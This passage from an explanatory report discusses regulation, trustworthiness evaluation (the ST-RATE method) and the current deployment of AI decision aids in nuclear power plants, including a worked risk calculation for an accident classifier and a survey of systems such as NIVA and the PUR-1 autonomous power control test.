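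US regulations allow only licensed operators to work the reactor's controls, but are less clear about responsibility for advice. The three regulators leave this question open, noting that once a machine takes part in a decision, the human "may or may not be responsible for the behaviour of the machine", which could affect how operators are licensed. They also use an AI aid for control room decisions as a worked example. No standard covers such an aid, so they would expect the owner to find the nearest standards, identify where these don't fit and deal with the remaining risk. They state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance.

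The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, includes sections on human factors and explainability. It offers expert opinion to member states, but it is not binding and does not represent their consensus.

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which is legally binding, classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. A system that trips a reactor would presumably qualify, but it is uncertain whether one that only advises operators would, because the Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people. If an advisory system did qualify, its developer would have to make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and meet requirements for accuracy and robustness. The people overseeing it would have to understand its limits,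 stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, and be able to override it. The Act also gives people affected by certain decisions made using high-risk AI a right to an explanation, but this right does not cover AI used in critical infrastructure. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

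None of this tells an owner how reliable a diagnostic aid has to be, or how to prove it.

### A method for judging trustworthiness

Khalid, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Socio‐Technical Risk‐Informed AI‐Driven Automation Trustworthiness Evaluation (ST‐RATE)*, try to fill this gap. They found two kinds of method in earlier research. One compares the system's output with known right answers, but plants rarely have the data this requires, and the limits it uses are unconnected to plant risk. The other scores the system on attributes such as reliability, safety and explainability, but researchers disagree about which attributes count and how to measure them. One study of this second kind used experts' probability estimates to rate the trustworthiness of an automated control system at 78 per cent, a figure with no clear use for a regulator.

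Khalid and colleagues define trustworthiness as the degree of confidence that a system will work as expected in the conditions where people use it. Their method has three parts:

1. Operators, managers and regulators agree on what the system must achieve and set a limit for each measure, such as the rate of false alarms or the frequency of core damage.
2. Analysts describe the conditions of use as probability distributions. They then sample from these in a simulation that combines the AI, the people and the physics of the plant, and includes rare conditions outside the AI's training.
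3. They compare the spread of results with the limit. If every result is within it, the system is fully trustworthy for that use. If every result is outside, it is untrustworthy. If the results straddle the limit, the probability of staying within it is the measure of trustworthiness.

A much simplified calculation shows how this might work for an accident classifier. The risk that wrong diagnoses add is:

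added core damage frequency = f × e × w × h

Wrong diagnoses add f × e × w × h to the yearly frequency of core damage, where f is how often the accident happens per year, e is the share of diagnoses that are wrong, w is the share of wrong diagnoses that the crew follows, and h is the chance that following one leads to core damage. If the accident happens once in 200 years, 2 per cent of diagnoses are wrong, and h is 5 per cent, the added frequency is w × 5 in a million per year. The NRC's guidance on risk-informed changes treats an increase of less than 1 in a million per year as very small, so w would have to be below 20 per cent for the increase to qualify.

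| What analysts know about w | Added core damage, per million years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 5 and 15% | 0.25 to 0.75 | Fully trustworthy |
| Nothing, so any value from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 0 to 5 | 20% confidence |
| Between 40 and 60% | 2 to 3 | Untrustworthy |

The classifier is the same in all three rows, but its rating depends on how often crews follow it when it is wrong. Experiments with operators have hardly measured this. A full analysis would also subtract the risk that correct diagnoses remove.

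Khalid and colleagues present the method as suitable for cases with little data and less dependent on expert judgement, but that seems optimistic for accident diagnosis. Analysts would have to choose a distribution for w, and without crew trials they would be guessing. A rating of "fully trustworthy" also holds only for the conditions the analysts put in, so an accident nobody thought of would not lower it, though they can add conditions later. A companion paper first demonstrates the method on an automated fire watch, a simpler job than diagnosing a LOCA.

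### Explanations or demonstrated reliability

Explainability was the most common attribute in the studies that Khalid and colleagues reviewed. They still built their method around risk limits, partly because judgements of explainability are subjective. Their choice is one side of a disagreement about what regulators should ask for.

The argument for relying on demonstrated reliability is that regulators can check it. They can set a maximum error rate, choose the test accidents themselves and fail any model that exceeds the limit. They have no comparable pass mark for explanations, and requiring explanations might do harm, since those in Xu and colleagues' experiment with the public made wrong advice more harmful. Testing in a simulator also takes little computing power. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model is wrong less than once in 1,000 accidents, a developer must test it on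 about 3,000 different accidents without a mistake. One desktop computer could simulate that many in under five months at the speed at which Qi and colleagues produced their dataset.

On the other side, Agarwal, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption*, consider explainability and trustworthiness critical to persuading the industry and its regulators to accept AI. Their example is fouled cooling-water equipment, where a mistake is far less dangerous than in an accident. A better argument for their view is that those 3,000 simulated accidents demonstrate reliability only in the simulator, and real accidents are too rare to supply the missing evidence. A network that had learned some quirk of the simulated runs could identify all of them correctly, and relevance scores are one of the few ways to notice this beforehand.

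The dispute depends largely on how far one trusts the test accidents to represent the plant. If they represent it well, an explanation adds little to a good test result. Otherwise, the result could be badly wrong, and an explanation might reveal why. Sceptics can reply that engineers will find a physical reason for any ranking of readings, but developers can test that reason by changing the reading in question.

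This suggests different requirements for developers and crews. Developers have months to study a model, so a regulator could reasonably require them to explain its behaviour and test whether the explanations are faithful. Because crews have only minutes, their performance in validation, including when the diagnosis is wrong, is a better basis for deciding whether their screens should show relevance scores, entry conditions or only the accident's name. Crews would still need a way to check a diagnosis, but they can use the plant's own readings even if the network remains opaque.

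### Where plants use AI at the end of 2026

AI has spread quickly through the US nuclear industry, mostly in office work. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes a report in IEEE Spectrum that the operators of nearly all 94 US reactors were offered AI this year and that most accepted.

The most widely available system is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), from the Californian company Atomic Canyon. Three industry bodies chose the company through a competition, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two assistants, one that answers questions from regulatory and technical documents and one that finds relevant past events at other plants. A third, for troubleshooting, was still in development in August. An engineer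 could use NIVA to look up what happened at Palo Verde, but NIVA does not read a plant's sensors to work out what is happening now. The IEEE Spectrum report says NIVA and the products of a competitor, Nuclearn, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

Training simulators may bring AI closer to operators. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* describes a partnership that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions announced in October 2026. The AI would help instructors write scenarios and summarise trainees' performance. Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data to develop decision support for operators, but has only announced this.

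AI has also controlled a real reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports a test on PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Researchers in Idaho adjusted its power by moving an auxiliary control rod, first with an ordinary automatic control loop and then with a model that had learned by trial and error. The reactor's own safety system could override both controllers throughout. Power control differs from diagnosis because the controller can measure the result of each move and correct it, while a crew may get no such feedback on a wrong diagnosis for ten minutes or more.

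China's plans go furthest. In July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented an AI architecture for ADANES, a proposed nuclear system driven by a particle accelerator. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) lists its five layers: shared data, models of the physics, control of the plant, coordination of AI agents, and "continuous evolution". Continuous evolution would be hard to reconcile with approval of a fixed version, unless the system froze and retested each change before using it. Zaremba also argues that the opacity of today's language models conflicts with the demands of nuclear safety.

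| System | Status | Diagnoses accidents in a live control room? |
|---|---|---|
| NIVA | Available to the US fleet | No; searches documents and past events |
| Nuclearn and GSE | Announced | No; training tools, with decision support planned |
| PUR-1 test | Carried out in 2026 | No; controls power |
| ADANES | Plan | No |
| Sensor monitoring at Limerick | In use | No; finds badly calibrated sensors |

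The last row is the most relevant to accident identification, because a faulty sensor can mislead a classifier. Verdantix's *Nuclear's Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI* reports that AI at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania found badly calibrated sensors before they forced costly power reductions, and that the plant's owner, Constellation, is extending the AI to its other plants. Verdantix, a consultancy, gives no error rates.

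It is harder to establish whether any plant in South Korea or China has machine-learning diagnosis of accidents in its control room. Many of the published designs, including AIDAA and Cho and Lee's display, come from those two countries. But research papers don't reliably show what utilities have installed, since a utility can buy or build such a system without publishing anything about it.
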